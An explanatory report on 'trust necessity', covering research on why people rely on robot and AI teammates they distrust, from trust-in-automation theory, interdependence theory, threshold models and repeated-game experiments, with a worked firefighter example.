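# Trust necessity: why people rely on robot and AI teammates they distrust

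## What does trust necessity mean?

Trust necessity means having to work with a partner one does not trust, because the task is impossible or too dangerous without that partner. The phrase comes from psychologists who model how people play repeated games, and robotics researchers later applied it to rescue work with robots. Suppose a firefighter is searching a burnt building for gas leaks with a wheeled robot. She calls the robot to a valve and it does not come. A few minutes later she finds a damaged pipe that she cannot inspect without it. She may think the robot useless, or worse, but she calls it again because otherwise she must leave the pipe unchecked. Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues (2024), in *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, staged nearly this scene in Bristol with 22 participants, most of them members of the public. Participants whose robots had gone silent generally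 returned to the joint tasks once the robots responded again, although they stood to lose only points.

A firefighter and a robot of this kind form a human-robot team, in which people and at least partly autonomous robots depend on each other to reach a shared goal. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, describe existing robots as teleoperated, meaning a person steers them from a distance. They expect future robots to have some autonomy in how they pursue a mission's goals, which would also allow a robot to delay answering a teammate's call. Two experimenters drove the Bristol robots, which only seemed autonomous, and no participant said they suspected this.

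Few papers use the term "trust necessity". Much of the relevant research is older work on trust in automation such as autopilots and plant controllers, and some of its terms are a poor fit for people who have no choice but to rely on the machine.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. In this definition, which is still widely used, the agent can be a person or a machine. Reliance, by contrast, is a behaviour. The firefighter relies on the robot when she lets the inspection depend on it, whether or not she trusts it.

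Lee and See place several steps between trust and reliance, using a scheme from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but not have time to engage it. Circumstances can also make people rely on a machine even when their trust alone would not.

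Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust one step closer to action, as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another ...". This willingness rests on an expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the trustor, whether or not the trustor can monitor or control that party. Lee and See call this the most widely used definition of trust and class it as defining an intention. The firefighter is willing to depend on the robot only in the sense that she chooses to call it. She lacks the expectation, so she does not trust the robot on this definition either. Someone who expects the robot to do well but is unwilling to be vulnerable to it would trust it by Lee and See's definition but not by Mayer and colleagues' definition.

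Annette Baier argued in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that one can rely on people without trusting them, because someone who trusts can be betrayed, while someone who merely relies can only be disappointed. Her example was Kant's neighbours, who told the time by his regular habits but would have had no grievance against him if he had slept in one morning. In *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014), Katherine Hawley argued that to trust someone to do something is to believe that she has a commitment to do it and to rely on her to meet it. Distrust, on this account, involves the same belief without the reliance.

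Hawley's account explains why nobody distrusts a stranger for failing to bring them lunch. But it also makes non-reliance part of distrust, so a firefighter could not, by definition, rely on a robot she distrusts. For this report, it is better to treat distrust as the expectation that a partner will fail or act against one's goals, which a person can hold whether or not they rely on that partner.

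People also disagree about whether a machine can betray anyone. One of the Bristol participants thought of trust as a human quality and said, "I don't know if I give trust, but I do rely on things". Another suspected the unresponsive robots of doing something selfish, which is how people complain when they feel let down.

Since trust or distrust can go with reliance or with its absence, there are four cases:

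| | Relies on the robot | Does not rely on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusts it** | She calls the robot because she expects it to come and do the job. | She expects it to come, but she has no time to call or is quicker alone. |
| **Distrusts it** | She expects it to fail her and calls it anyway. | She works alone, finds another partner or withdraws. |

Forced reliance is reliance that continues because every alternative is impossible, forbidden or worse. It is easiest to see when a person distrusts a robot but still uses it, though such use is not always forced. People also rely on a partner they distrust out of habit, or to test it when little is at stake. A person who trusts the robot may also have no alternative, but she is unlikely to notice until she loses that trust, because she would have chosen the robot anyway.

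The table leaves out people who neither trust nor distrust, such as a firefighter who met the robot a minute ago and has no particular expectations of it. In the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee of researchers argues for measuring distrust separately from trust. Its working hypothesis is that actively suspecting a teammate differs in kind from looking for grounds to trust one, and that people may switch between the two. Studies of trust in technology often do not separate trust from distrust, and the committee thinks this may be because influential questionnaires have treated them as parts of one scale. It also observes that many studies of system performance define or measure trust as reliance on, or compliance with, another agent. Such a study would count the firefighter as trusting her robot if she relied on it.

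### Calibration and the freedom to stop

Lee and See mainly ask whether people trust machines as much as the machines' capabilities warrant. They call the match between trust and capability "calibration". Trust that exceeds a machine's capability is "overtrust", and trust that falls short of it is "distrust". This report uses "distrust" in its ordinary sense, so a firefighter who expects a bad robot to fail distrusts it, even though her trust is well calibrated in Lee and See's terms.

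Good calibration can be coarse or fine-grained. Lee and See use "resolution" for how precisely trust distinguishes levels of capability, and "specificity" for whether trust applies to a particular function or moment. With high specificity, the firefighter could trust the robot's gas sensor but doubt that the robot will answer a call, or doubt the robot during a radio failure but not afterwards.

Lee and See take two more terms from Parasuraman and Riley (1997) for failures in behaviour. Misuse is relying on a machine inappropriately. For example, when the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is rejecting a capable machine, as some paper mill operators did when they rejected automated controllers and undermined the benefits these might have brought.

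Both terms presuppose that people can choose whether to rely on the machine. The crew could have intervened, and the mill operators could do without the controllers. If their trust was at fault, better trust should have led to better behaviour. That inference fails for someone who cannot switch the machine off. Suppose the robot answers half of all calls and the firefighter expects it to answer exactly half. Her trust is perfectly calibrated, but she still depends on the robot far more than she would with a human colleague at hand. It would be odd to call this misuse, because misuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense is inadvertent and she knows what she is doing. She also does not have the option of disuse.

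This is a fault in the vocabulary more than in the theory. In Lee and See's scheme, circumstances can make people's behaviour differ from their intentions, and they acknowledge that treating reliance as either engaging or disengaging is a simplification. Relying on a poor performer is also not always a mistake, even when people have a free choice. The National Academies committee draws on an argument by Chiou and Lee (2021) that a person may do well to rely on an AI that is worse than they are at a task, if this frees their attention for something more important.

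### What people trust or distrust in a robot

Emergency teams often form on the spot from people and machines with no shared history. Their members then depend on what organisational researchers call swift trust, the provisional trust that teammates extend before they know each other. Milivojevic and colleagues adopt an existing list of factors that influence it in human-robot teams: the environment, each person's general tendency to trust, surface cues such as a robot's looks, and "imported information", meaning what people already believe about this kind of partner or about whoever supplied it. Their interviews contain examples of the last two. One participant reasoned that the university would not have brought in a machine it expected to fail. Another was reassured because the robots looked like little Mars rovers, while a third dismissed the same robots as toys.

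Swift trust and forced reliance both occur when a task is urgent, and they are easy to confuse. A team forms swift trust before it has evidence about a partner's reliability, while forced reliance can continue even after the evidence suggests the partner is unreliable. A team that starts a search on swift trust can be in forced reliance a few minutes later if the partner fails to answer a single call.

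The unanswered call damages different parts of trust, depending on what the person had trusted the robot for. Milivojevic and colleagues, like Webb and Hunt, follow a model by Lewis and Marsh (2022) that divides trust into three components. Capability is whether the robot can do the task, and predictability is whether it behaves as people have learned to expect. Integrity, in this literature, is the robot's perceived commitment to the team's goals. Older lists of components are similar but not identical. Mayer and colleagues defined integrity as keeping to principles that the trustor accepts, and used a separate component, benevolence, for whether the other party's motives agree with the trustor's own. The robot literature groups most of this moral side of trust under integrity.

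Integrity is the most disputed of the components. When Milivojevic and colleagues asked participants which mattered most, capability came first and predictability second. About a quarter chose integrity, and many questioned whether the word applies to a robot. Lee and See had raised the same difficulty for automation in general. They noted that a machine has no intentions, although it embodies those of its designers, and that people may attribute motives to it as it grows more sophisticated. That attribution is enough to make integrity relevant to trust necessity. A firefighter who thinks the robot has put its own goals before hers has lost trust in its integrity, even if she is wrong to think it has motives.

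She may also be mistaken about what it was doing. For *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a computer game in which a robot puts off the player's call because it is helping someone out of the building. The robot is serving the team's goal, but the player cannot see this and may lose trust in it. The National Academies committee says more generally that people may distrust an AI system that performs well, because it acts on wider information than they have and so appears to pursue other goals.

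### Two senses of the phrase

Researchers first wrote about trust necessity in the context of repeated games, not emergencies. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Strategic Interaction* (Juvina, Lebiere and Gonzalez, 2015) introduced a computer model of people playing such games. *Cognitive Model of Trust Dynamics Predicts Human Behavior* (Collins, Juvina and Gluck, 2016) used that model and described trust necessity as "the need to establish trust with the other player". This need grows while both players keep harming each other, and it gives a player a reason to make the first friendly move.

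Collins and colleagues mention compulsion only as background. They imagine a person with little inclination to trust who "must interact with someone who has shown low trustworthiness". They expect this person to at least try to establish trust, on the assumption that the other party may change, and they call this the proactive side of trust. If trust were only a reaction to evidence, the person would feel distrust and nothing more would happen.

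*Toward a Unified Theory of Learned Trust in Interpersonal and Human-Machine Interactions* (Juvina, Collins and colleagues, 2019) includes "perceived trust necessity" in a general theory of trust. It is an antecedent of trust on the trustor's side, alongside the cognitive ability to detect signs of trustworthiness. The theory proposes that how much people think they need a trusting relationship affects how much they trust, beyond the effect of what the partner has done to earn it.

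Two years later, Collins and Juvina (2021), in *Trust Miscalibration Is Sometimes Necessary*, treated trust, distrust and trust necessity as three separate states of their model. The model is in trust necessity when trust is low and the need for it is high, and in distrust when both are low. In their usage, then, a person in trust necessity is not in distrust at that moment, which is easy to miss when reading their work alongside the robotics papers. Their experiment also shows that trust necessity requires little compulsion, since participants received 40 points in each round to divide among three partners and were free to keep all 40.

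Webb and colleagues cite the 2019 theory but use the phrase differently. They write that in an emergency people "must try to continue working with a robot despite diverging attitudes". The words "try to" retain some of the older idea, but the necessity now comes from the situation and concerns what people do. In their game, for example, the player could not put out some of the fires without the robot.

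For the game theorists, trust necessity is therefore a motive to build trust, while for Webb and colleagues it is a constraint on action. Either can exist without the other. A player with 40 points and no obligation to share them may still want to win back a partner. A firefighter who will never see a robot again may have no interest in mending relations with it but still need it to inspect a pipe. If a human colleague could do the inspection, she would no longer be constrained, but any wish she had to get on better with the robot could well remain. From here on, "trust necessity" means the motive in discussions of repeated games and the constraint everywhere else, and "forced reliance" means the behaviour that the constraint produces.

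## What makes people rely on a teammate they distrust?

People rely on a robot they distrust when they expect a worse result from even their best alternative. A firefighter can generally either get the job done without the robot, alone or with a different partner, or give the job up. She is forced to rely on the robot only when both options look worse than using it.

### How a situation takes away alternatives

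Some jobs need two agents. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) give the example of a robot that can lift 50 pounds and needs help with anything heavier. A firefighter also needs help to lift a beam that is too heavy for her, but she could look for another helper or leave the beam where it is.

Johnson and colleagues say that someone is dependent when she lacks a capacity she needs to do an activity competently, where capacities include knowledge, skills, abilities and resources such as time and energy. They call interdependence "hard" when the joint activity cannot go ahead without it, and "soft" when the parties could manage separately but do better together, as when one warns the other to watch her step. Hard interdependence does not necessarily force people to rely on a teammate, because they can abandon the activity. People can also be forced to rely on a teammate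 when there is no hard interdependence. For example, a firefighter may have every capacity she needs to enter a room full of gas and still find that sending the robot is the only tolerable choice.

Sometimes only the robot has the information, such as a gas reading from a room nobody has entered. Johnson and colleagues treat missing knowledge like any other missing capacity, but a person who lacks knowledge can usually still act. She can open the door without knowing whether there is gas behind it. Guessing is a worse option than knowing, but it still gives her an alternative to relying on the robot unless a guess would be useless, for example if she must find one leaking valve among hundreds. She also can't easily tell when the robot is wrong, because she has nothing to compare its readings with.

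People may send a robot they distrust because going themselves is dangerous. A firefighter can still enter a room herself, but she might die. How much this affects her choice depends on how great the danger is and how she weighs it. Two people who distrust a robot equally may therefore act differently, one sending it and the other going in person.

Lack of time can rule out an alternative or only make it worse, depending on the deadline. Johnson and colleagues describe a robot that can fetch a can of soda but not within 30 seconds, which they count as a lack of capacity. Suppose a person needs 20 minutes to inspect a gas pipe alone. She cannot do it in time if leaking gas will reach a flame in 10 minutes, but she can, with little margin, if it will take 25. A short deadline may also rule out waiting for a colleague or a better robot, and it leaves less time to check the robot's work.

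When a person's workload is high, her other duties keep her from doing the teammate's task herself. She could inspect the pipe, but she would have to stop watching the ceiling or leave a casualty alone. She loses that option only when she cannot interrupt her other duties even for a moment.

Orders can make people rely on a robot they distrust by forbidding the alternatives. Johnson and colleagues mention authority structures that permit or prohibit actions. A firefighter whose commander tells her to send the robot could still physically go in herself, but she would face discipline for it. The order makes going in herself a worse option, and if she would never disobey, it removes that option altogether. An order can also forbid withdrawal, which a physical obstacle such as a heavy beam cannot do. The commander may also be the one who compares the options, while the crew has to rely on the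 robot. A commander who trusts a robot can therefore impose it on a crew that does not, even if the crew could do better without it.

### Staying with a partner for want of a better one

Psychologists described this kind of comparison in human relationships long before anyone applied it to robots. In *The Social Psychology of Groups* (1959), John Thibaut and Harold Kelley set out interdependence theory, which distinguishes how satisfying a relationship is from how much a person depends on it. They proposed that people decide whether to stay by comparing the relationship with a "comparison level for alternatives", the lowest outcome they will accept given what else is available. A person will therefore stay in a relationship that makes her unhappy if the alternatives are bad enough.

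Rusbult, Martz and Agnew (1998), in *The Investment Model Scale*, describe someone with poor alternatives as having "no choice but to persist". They count other partners, friends, family and managing on one's own as alternatives, which is close to the firefighter's list. They add another source of dependence, investments, which are resources that a person would lose, or that would be worth less, if the relationship ended, such as mutual friends and shared possessions. A rescue team might similarly use half its air supply getting a robot to the right floor. The team can't recover that air, so logically it should count only if using it has changed the team's options. It often has, because a team with less air is less able to go in without the robot.

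Accepting help can also worsen a person's alternatives, because managing one dependence can create another. Johnson and colleagues point out that a blind person who takes a guide dog then needs a way to tell the dog where to go. A firefighter who sends a robot ahead then depends on its radio link, and when the link fails, she may be too far from the pipe to take over.

The evidence that alternatives can outweigh satisfaction comes from abusive relationships, a much graver setting than teamwork. Rusbult and Martz (1995), in *Remaining in an Abusive Relationship*, analysed intake interviews at a shelter for battered women. Women with poorer economic alternatives felt more committed to their partners, as did women who had invested more, for instance by marrying. Rusbult, Agnew and Arriaga (2011), in *The Investment Model of Commitment Processes*, report that alternatives and investments were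 strongly related to whether these women stayed committed and returned. Satisfaction was weakly related or not significantly related, depending on how the researchers measured it. Rusbult and colleagues argue that a rational person may go back if she has nowhere better to go and would lose too much by leaving, although many people had attributed such returns to irrationality or a disordered personality. The three studies in *Running on empty*, which developed a questionnaire on nonvoluntary dependence, fit this account. Scores on it were associated with commitment, investments and alternatives, but not with satisfaction.

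These findings carry over to robots only in part. They concern satisfaction, whereas the firefighter's problem is that she expects little of the robot. These psychologists also include attachment in commitment, and she has had no time to become attached. Thibaut and Kelley thought that mutual dependence limits how far either party can abuse the other, because each has some power over the other. The firefighter has no such power over the robot, which loses nothing if she walks away. Razin and Feigh (2021), in *Committing to interdependence*, note that its manufacturer may lose sales and reputation, but that does not help her during the fire.

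Razin and Feigh had already extended the theory to automation in *Toward Interactional Trust for Humans and Automation* (2019). In the later paper they tested it on 60 people, who read short scenarios with tables of payoffs and chose whether to trust the other party. The other party was sometimes a person, such as a stranger minding luggage, and sometimes a machine, such as a robot giving directions in a fire. Variables describing who controls whose payoffs predicted the choices better than standard game theory, most versions of which did little better than chance on new cases. The pattern was similar for people and machines. But participants had no time limit and only read about the danger, so the study is better evidence of how people compare payoffs than of how they behave in an emergency.

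### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented figures, a firefighter has to shut a valve. She values success at 100 and an injury at −500. If she works alone, her probability of success is 0.2 and her probability of injury is 0.1, so the expected value is 0.2 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = −30. If she uses the robot, its probability of success is 0.4 and her probability of injury is 0.01, so the expected value is 0.4 × 100 − 0.01 × 500 = 35. Withdrawing is worth 0.

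Her best choice is to rely on the robot, even though she thinks it will probably fail. She should use it even if she thought its chance of success was only slightly above one in twenty, because she would lose almost nothing if it failed.

Now suppose that each failure by the robot causes a further loss of 80, perhaps because it damages the valve. The robot fails with probability 0.6, so the value of relying on it falls by 48 to −13, and she should withdraw. For a robot with success probability *p*, relying is now worth 180*p* − 85, so the robot would need to succeed with probability above about 0.47 to be worth using.

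Finally, suppose fire has blocked the way out and staying put is worth −100. Relying on the robot is still worth −13, but it is the best option again.

| Illustrative value of each option | Failure costs nothing extra | Failure costs 80 | Failure costs 80, and she is trapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on the robot | **35** | −13 | **−13** |
| Work alone | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| Withdraw, or stay put if trapped | 0 | **0** | −100 |

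The robot is no better in the last column than in the one before, but the alternative is now working alone, at −30, and the robot needs a success probability of about 0.31 to beat that. The calculation slightly overrates both ways of acting, because a failed attempt would also leave her trapped. Subtracting another 100 for every failure lowers the value of relying on the robot to −73 and of working alone to −110, but relying on the robot is still better than staying put.

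Other pressures change different parts of the calculation. If the valve takes two to turn, her chance of success alone falls to zero. If her workload is heavy, working alone is worth less, by the value of whatever she neglects in the meantime. An order can add a penalty for withdrawing, the option in the last row. In the middle column, a penalty of 20 would be enough to make her use the robot. People don't make this calculation in a burning building, and she could only guess at the probabilities. The example shows only that it can be sensible to use a robot one expects to fail, and that the choice can reverse twice while her opinion of the robot stays the same.

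### Trust as a threshold

Some models of trust cannot produce this result. Marsh (1994), in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, wanted software agents to be able to make decisions based on trust. In a later textbook chapter, *And so, to Calculations*, Marsh explains that an agent compares the trust it has in a partner with the trust that the situation needs. The trust it needs is the cooperation threshold:

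cooperation threshold = (perceived risk ÷ perceived competence) × importance

The trust it has in that situation is:

situational trust = utility × importance × general trust in the partner

Utility and importance lie between 0 and 1. Trust ranges from −1 to just under 1, and negative values stand for distrust. The agent cooperates if its situational trust is higher than the threshold.

Neither formula includes what happens if the agent does not cooperate. A blocked exit would probably raise the perceived risk, and with it the threshold, so under these formulas a trapped firefighter would become less likely to use the robot. Importance makes no difference, because it multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels out. Marsh notices that a more important job has a higher threshold in the formula, even though someone who badly wants a job done may accept poor work rather than none.

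Marsh allows any costs and benefits to go into utility, so it could include the cost of having no way out, but utility only scales the trust that is already there. If the firefighter's general trust in the robot is negative, a higher utility makes her situational trust more negative. Marsh also sets any threshold below zero to zero, so in the basic model an agent never cooperates with a partner it distrusts. A negative threshold would mean cooperating with a distrusted partner, which Marsh associates with espionage and leaves out "for now".

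Marsh does offer an optional term that comes close to what is missing. It lowers the threshold by the amount of regret that the agent expects to feel if it does not act. For example, a hypothetical risk of 0.3, competence of 0.4 and importance of 0.8 give a threshold of 0.6. If the firefighter expects to regret inaction by 0.9, the threshold falls to −0.3, and she would cooperate with a robot that she trusted at −0.2. Marsh's model can therefore represent forced reliance, but only if it includes this term and allows the threshold to go below zero.

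Detweiler and Broekens's model in *Trust in Online Technology* also fails to explain why people rely on a teammate they distrust. In the model, the amount of trust a person needs rises with the intensity of her goal, her lack of control over the partner and her doubts about its ability, and falls with her general propensity to trust. If the partner is human, doubts about benevolence also raise it. Unless her trust matches the amount required, they write, "no depending can take place". A trapped firefighter badly wants to get out, has little control over the robot and doubts its ability, so under this model she would need a great deal of trust, and without it she would have to stay where she was. Their experiment could not have exposed this problem, because the 26 participants who finished it were trying out a mock investment website and could have closed the page at any time. The researchers'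 attempts to vary the software's apparent ability and the users' control had no significant effect, so the model has little experimental support even for people with a free choice.

Razin and Feigh do include alternatives. They adapt a trust index from the psychologist John Gottman's research on couples. When the alternative is worth the same whatever the robot would have done, the index reduces to:

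trust index = (value of success − value of alternative) ÷ (value of success − value of failure)

In this case, one minus the index is the success probability that the robot needs. Razin and Feigh call trust "freely given" when the index is between 0.5 and 1, and "forced or coerced" when it is between 0 and 0.5. Their example of forced or coerced trust is a driver deciding whether to let a car drive itself, with an index of 0.29. Her own payoffs weigh slightly against it because a failure would be catastrophic, but the car's good performance would be valuable enough to tempt her.

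These labels do not suit the firefighter. Once the small risk of injury is included, success with the robot is worth 95 to her and failure −85. When she can withdraw, the index is 95 ÷ 180, or about 0.53. When she is trapped and her best alternative is −30, it is about 0.69. Her trust would therefore count as more freely given after the fire had blocked her way out. Razin and Feigh do recognise compulsion when the alternatives are bad enough to push the index above 1, and they describe the result as a coerced over-trust. But the index passes 1 only when relying on the robot would be better than the alternative even if the robot were certain to fail, and most forced reliance is less extreme than that.

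The index is more useful as a guide to what people do. Razin and Feigh reanalysed games that 116 students had played against one another for money. Players often trusted a partner when the index was below 0.5, provided that the partner had some reason to cooperate and that the partner's influence over their winnings was about 2.7 times as large as their own reluctance. They did so despite their reluctance because the partner controlled so much of what they could win. However, each game offered only two choices, so players couldn't look for another partner.

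### The objection that she trusts it a little

If the firefighter sends the robot because it is her best chance, one could say that she does trust it a little, since she expects more from it than from anything else she could do. Detweiler and Broekens would seemingly have to agree, because on their model she could not have depended on the robot without enough trust. But they also accept that people can rely on things without trusting them.

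The objection is partly right. She must believe that the robot has some chance of success, and she is also counting on it to keep her safe. If she thought that using it carried the same 0.1 risk of injury as working alone, relying on it would be worth −10 in the first version of the example, and she would withdraw. She therefore trusts the robot to keep her safe but distrusts its ability to shut the valve, a combination that Lee and See's notion of specificity allows.

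However, she may have very little confidence that the robot can shut the valve. In the first version of the example, a chance of success only slightly above 0.05 would justify using it. If someone who expects a robot to fail about nineteen times in twenty still trusts it a little, then hardly anyone distrusts a machine they use, and "distrust" is no longer a very useful word for describing them.

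The objection also makes trust depend on the wrong things. The firefighter gives the robot the same 0.4 chance of success throughout the example, and her choice changes with the cost of failure and the state of the exit. If her choice measured her trust, a fire in the corridor would make her trust the robot more. In a better example, Marsh trusts his brother in general but certainly not to fly a plane, and he asks whether that would change if everyone else on board were incapacitated. He leaves the question to the reader, but in the terms used here he would surely rely on his brother, even though his brother would be no better at flying than before.

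Even when the alternatives are poor, relying on a robot is not always justified. If the trapped firefighter suspected that the robot was working against her, she might put its chance of success well below 0.31. She would then do better to go for the valve alone, despite the danger.

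## How does needing a partner change the way people treat it?

The firefighter at the valve had only one decision to make, but someone who deals with the same partner repeatedly can also try to change how that partner behaves, for instance by cooperating first after a run of bad rounds. In the 2015 model by Juvina and colleagues, which covers this behaviour, trust necessity means the motive to build trust.

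The model grew out of an experiment that Juvina, Lebiere and colleagues (2012) describe in *Generalization of Learning in Games of Strategic Interaction*. They put 120 people into pairs, and each pair played 200 rounds of Prisoner's Dilemma and 200 rounds of Chicken, in either order. In both games, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Over the long run, players do best in Prisoner's Dilemma if both keep cooperating, and in Chicken if they take turns defecting. Despite this difference, pairs found the best solution to one game more often if they had already played the other. Players who cooperated more in the first game gave higher ratings of trust after it, and higher ratings went with more cooperation in the second game. The researchers concluded that trust carried over from the first game to the second, even though the best moves differed.

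Trust alone could not explain how some pairs recovered from a bad start. When both players defect, each has evidence that the other is untrustworthy and so has a reason to defect again, which reinforces the distrust. Yet players in this position sometimes risked cooperating, and gave up if the other player did not reciprocate. To reproduce this behavior, Juvina and colleagues added a variable called "willingness to invest in trust" to their model.

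### Two counters and three rewards

When Collins and colleagues tested the model in 2016, they used these payoffs:

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 each | 1 each |
| Both defect | −1 each | −4 each |
| Only one defects | 4 for the defector, −4 for the cooperator | 4 for the defector, −1 for the cooperator |

In a single round of Prisoner's Dilemma, a player does better by defecting, whatever the other player does. But if both players keep defecting, each loses a point per round when they could gain one by cooperating.

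The model plays each round in three steps. First, it searches its record of past rounds for those that followed the same pair of moves as the latest round, and predicts the partner's most common move in them. It then chooses the move with the highest learned value given this prediction. Finally, it turns the result of the round into a reward, which raises or lowers the value of the move it made.

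The reward need not be the model's own payoff. It could also be the partner's payoff, the sum of the two or the difference between them, and each would teach the model to play differently. Juvina and colleagues found that no single reward reproduced what people did over a whole game. They therefore let the reward change during play, depending on two counters called "trust" and "trust-invest". Trust tracks how trustworthy the partner has been, and trust-invest tracks trust necessity. Both start at zero and change after each round:

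| Result of the round | Trust | Trust-invest |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | rises | no change |
| Only the partner cooperates | rises | no change |
| Only the model cooperates | falls | falls |
| Both defect | falls | rises |

The counters select one of three rewards:

- **Trust is above zero.** The reward is the two players' combined payoff minus what the partner earned in the previous round. The subtraction helps to prevent exploitation. Mutual cooperation normally earns a reward of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, but just after the partner has defected and taken 4 points, it earns 1 + 1 − 4 = −2.
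- **Only trust-invest is above zero.** The reward is whatever the partner earns.
- **Neither is above zero.** The reward is the model's own payoff minus the partner's. This is more competitive than ordinary self-interest, because gaining a point each and losing a point each both earn a reward of 0.

A few rounds of Prisoner's Dilemma show how the parts work together. In this simplified example, every change to a counter is 1, and the model's behaviour changes as soon as its reward does. The actual model has to learn from a new reward before it plays differently.

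| Round | Model | Partner | Trust afterwards | Trust-invest afterwards | Next reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects | defects | −1 | 1 | partner's payoff |
| 2 | cooperates | defects | −2 | 0 | own payoff minus partner's |
| 3 | defects | defects | −3 | 1 | partner's payoff |
| 4 | cooperates | cooperates | −2 | 1 | partner's payoff |
| 5 | cooperates | cooperates | −1 | 1 | partner's payoff |
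| 6 | cooperates | cooperates | 0 | 1 | partner's payoff |
| 7 | cooperates | cooperates | 1 | 1 | combined payoff, less the partner's previous payoff |

The model starts with the competitive reward, so it defects. After both players defect, its reward becomes the partner's payoff, which is always higher if the model cooperates. The model therefore cooperates in round 2, but the partner defects, and this one defection brings back the competitive reward. After another round of mutual defection, the model cooperates again, and this time the partner does too. Trust-invest stays at 1 while both cooperate, so the model keeps cooperating even though trust is still negative. Trust turns positive after four rounds of mutual cooperation.

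An attempt can still happen when trust is very low, but the partner must then cooperate for longer before trust turns positive. The simplified model would also cooperate every second round with a partner who always defects, for as long as the game lasted.

The counters depend on the players' moves, not on how many points they lose. Trust-invest rises after mutual defection in both games, although each player loses 1 point in Prisoner's Dilemma and 4 in Chicken. Need in this sense is a running count that rises when both players defect and falls when a player cooperates but the partner does not. The firefighter's need for the robot was different because it depended on how bad her alternatives were.

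### Predictions for 320 players

Juvina and colleagues had adjusted the model by hand to fit data they already had. Predicting data that nobody has collected yet is harder. Collins, Juvina and colleagues published the model's predictions before the next study, in *Predicting Trust Dynamics and Transfer of Learning in Games of Strategic Interaction*.

Collins and colleagues then recruited 320 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, and assigned 20 to each of 16 conditions. Everyone played two games of 50 rounds for a $1 fee plus up to $2 depending on their points. Participants thought they were playing with another worker, but the partner was a simple program. Some programs copied the participant's previous move. Others did the same, except that they defected again if they had just defected against someone who cooperated. Each program also made some random moves, which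 were all cooperative in half of the conditions and all defections in the rest.

The round-by-round correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.66, compared with 0.87 in the original fit. It ranged from about zero to 0.96 across conditions. The four highest correlations came from the harsher program with random defections added. This partner defects so often that play varies little and is easier to predict.

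The model did worst where people played Chicken first. People were less likely than the model to keep defecting after both players had defected. Collins and colleagues suggest that their participants cared more about points because their pay depended on them, which wasn't true for the original participants, and because mutual defection loses so many points in Chicken. If so, people respond to how much they lose from a failure, which the counters leave out.

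The trust-invest counter itself made only a small difference. Removing it lowered the overall correlation from 0.66 to 0.61, a statistically significant drop. Five versions with neither counter did worse, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.50, although the best of them fitted people's behaviour better than the full model in 4 of the 16 conditions. The best evidence for trust-invest comes from the harshest partners. People still cooperated with these partners from time to time, even though the partners exploited it. The full model did too, while the version without trust-invest attempted cooperation less often. Collins and colleagues judged this difference from graphs, so it is suggestive but not precise.

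It is also unclear how many participants distrusted their partner. On a five-point scale, those whose partners made random defections rated their trust at 3.29 on average, compared with 4.02 for those whose partners made random cooperative moves. Even the lower average is above the midpoint. Stated trust after the first game only weakly predicted cooperation in the second, accounting for 10% of the variation.

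### Three partners and a cut in returns

Collins and colleagues expected trust-invest to matter more when a partner's behaviour changes during play, but in 2016 they had only simulations to support this. The experiment in *Trust Miscalibration Is Sometimes Necessary* included such a change. In each of 120 rounds, participants divided 40 points between themselves and three partners, all computer programs. A partner received four times what the participant sent and returned part of it. Up to round 70 the partners returned 75%, so participants got back three points for every point they sent. After that the partners returned 25% on average, so participants got back, on average, only what they had sent.

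The partners also differed in how often they were available. One accepted points in every round, one in about every third round and one in about every sixth. If a participant offered points to an absent partner, the points came back unchanged.

The researchers recruited 44 people and excluded 11. They used a clustering method to group participants by behaviour, and dropped the smallest group in each of two conditions because its data looked the most erratic. This is a questionable way to choose a sample, because the theory may fail to explain the very people whose behaviour is hard to interpret.

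The absences let the researchers test a prediction from the 2019 theory of Juvina and colleagues, that trust decays without evidence of either trustworthiness or untrustworthiness. In the first 70 rounds, participants sent more and more points to the partner who was always available and fewer and fewer to the other two, although all three were equally generous when present. Ratings after the game followed the same pattern, with average trust of 3.58 in the partner who was always available, 2.90 in the one available every third round and 2.76 in the one available every sixth.

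These results agree with the prediction, but participants also had a financial reason to behave this way. A point sent to the always-available partner earned two extra points, while a point sent to either of the others earned an average of only about two-thirds or one-third of a point because they were so often absent. Anyone trying to earn as much as possible would have favoured the always-available partner, even if they trusted all three equally. The ratings are better evidence of decay because they measure an attitude. However, participants gave them at the end, after 50 rounds of poor returns, so the ratings do not show the effect of absence alone.

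When the returns fell, participants sharply reduced what they sent to the always-available partner and briefly sent more to the other two. The researchers interpret this as trust necessity. They think people whose best relationship had failed were trying to develop trust in partners they had distrusted. Their new version of the model can produce this shift. It gets a positive reward based on what a partner earns when trust in that partner is low but trust-invest is high, and a negative reward for sending that partner anything when both are low.

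After the cut, the full model's correlation with participants' behaviour was 0.83, compared with 0.61 for a version without trust-invest and 0.41 for a version with neither counter. Before the cut, all three versions fitted the data about equally well, with correlations of 0.96 or 0.97, so the counters helped only once the partners had become less generous. This is a weaker test than the predictions published in 2016, because the researchers had fitted the model to these same data.

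The researchers also applied the model's rules to the participants' actual choices to infer each person's counter values. The inferred values correlated with the model's own at 0.99 for trust and 0.91 for trust-invest. These correlations add little evidence for the model, because the same rules produced both sets of values and the model already imitated the participants' choices. They do not show that people keep anything like these counters in their heads.

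### Were people rebuilding trust or trying other options?

There is a simpler explanation for the shift after round 70. The researchers based their game partly on the multi-armed bandit, a standard task in which a player chooses repeatedly among gambling machines with unknown payouts. Players have to balance using the best machine they have found against trying the others. If the best machine stops paying, it makes sense to try another, which has nothing to do with building a relationship.

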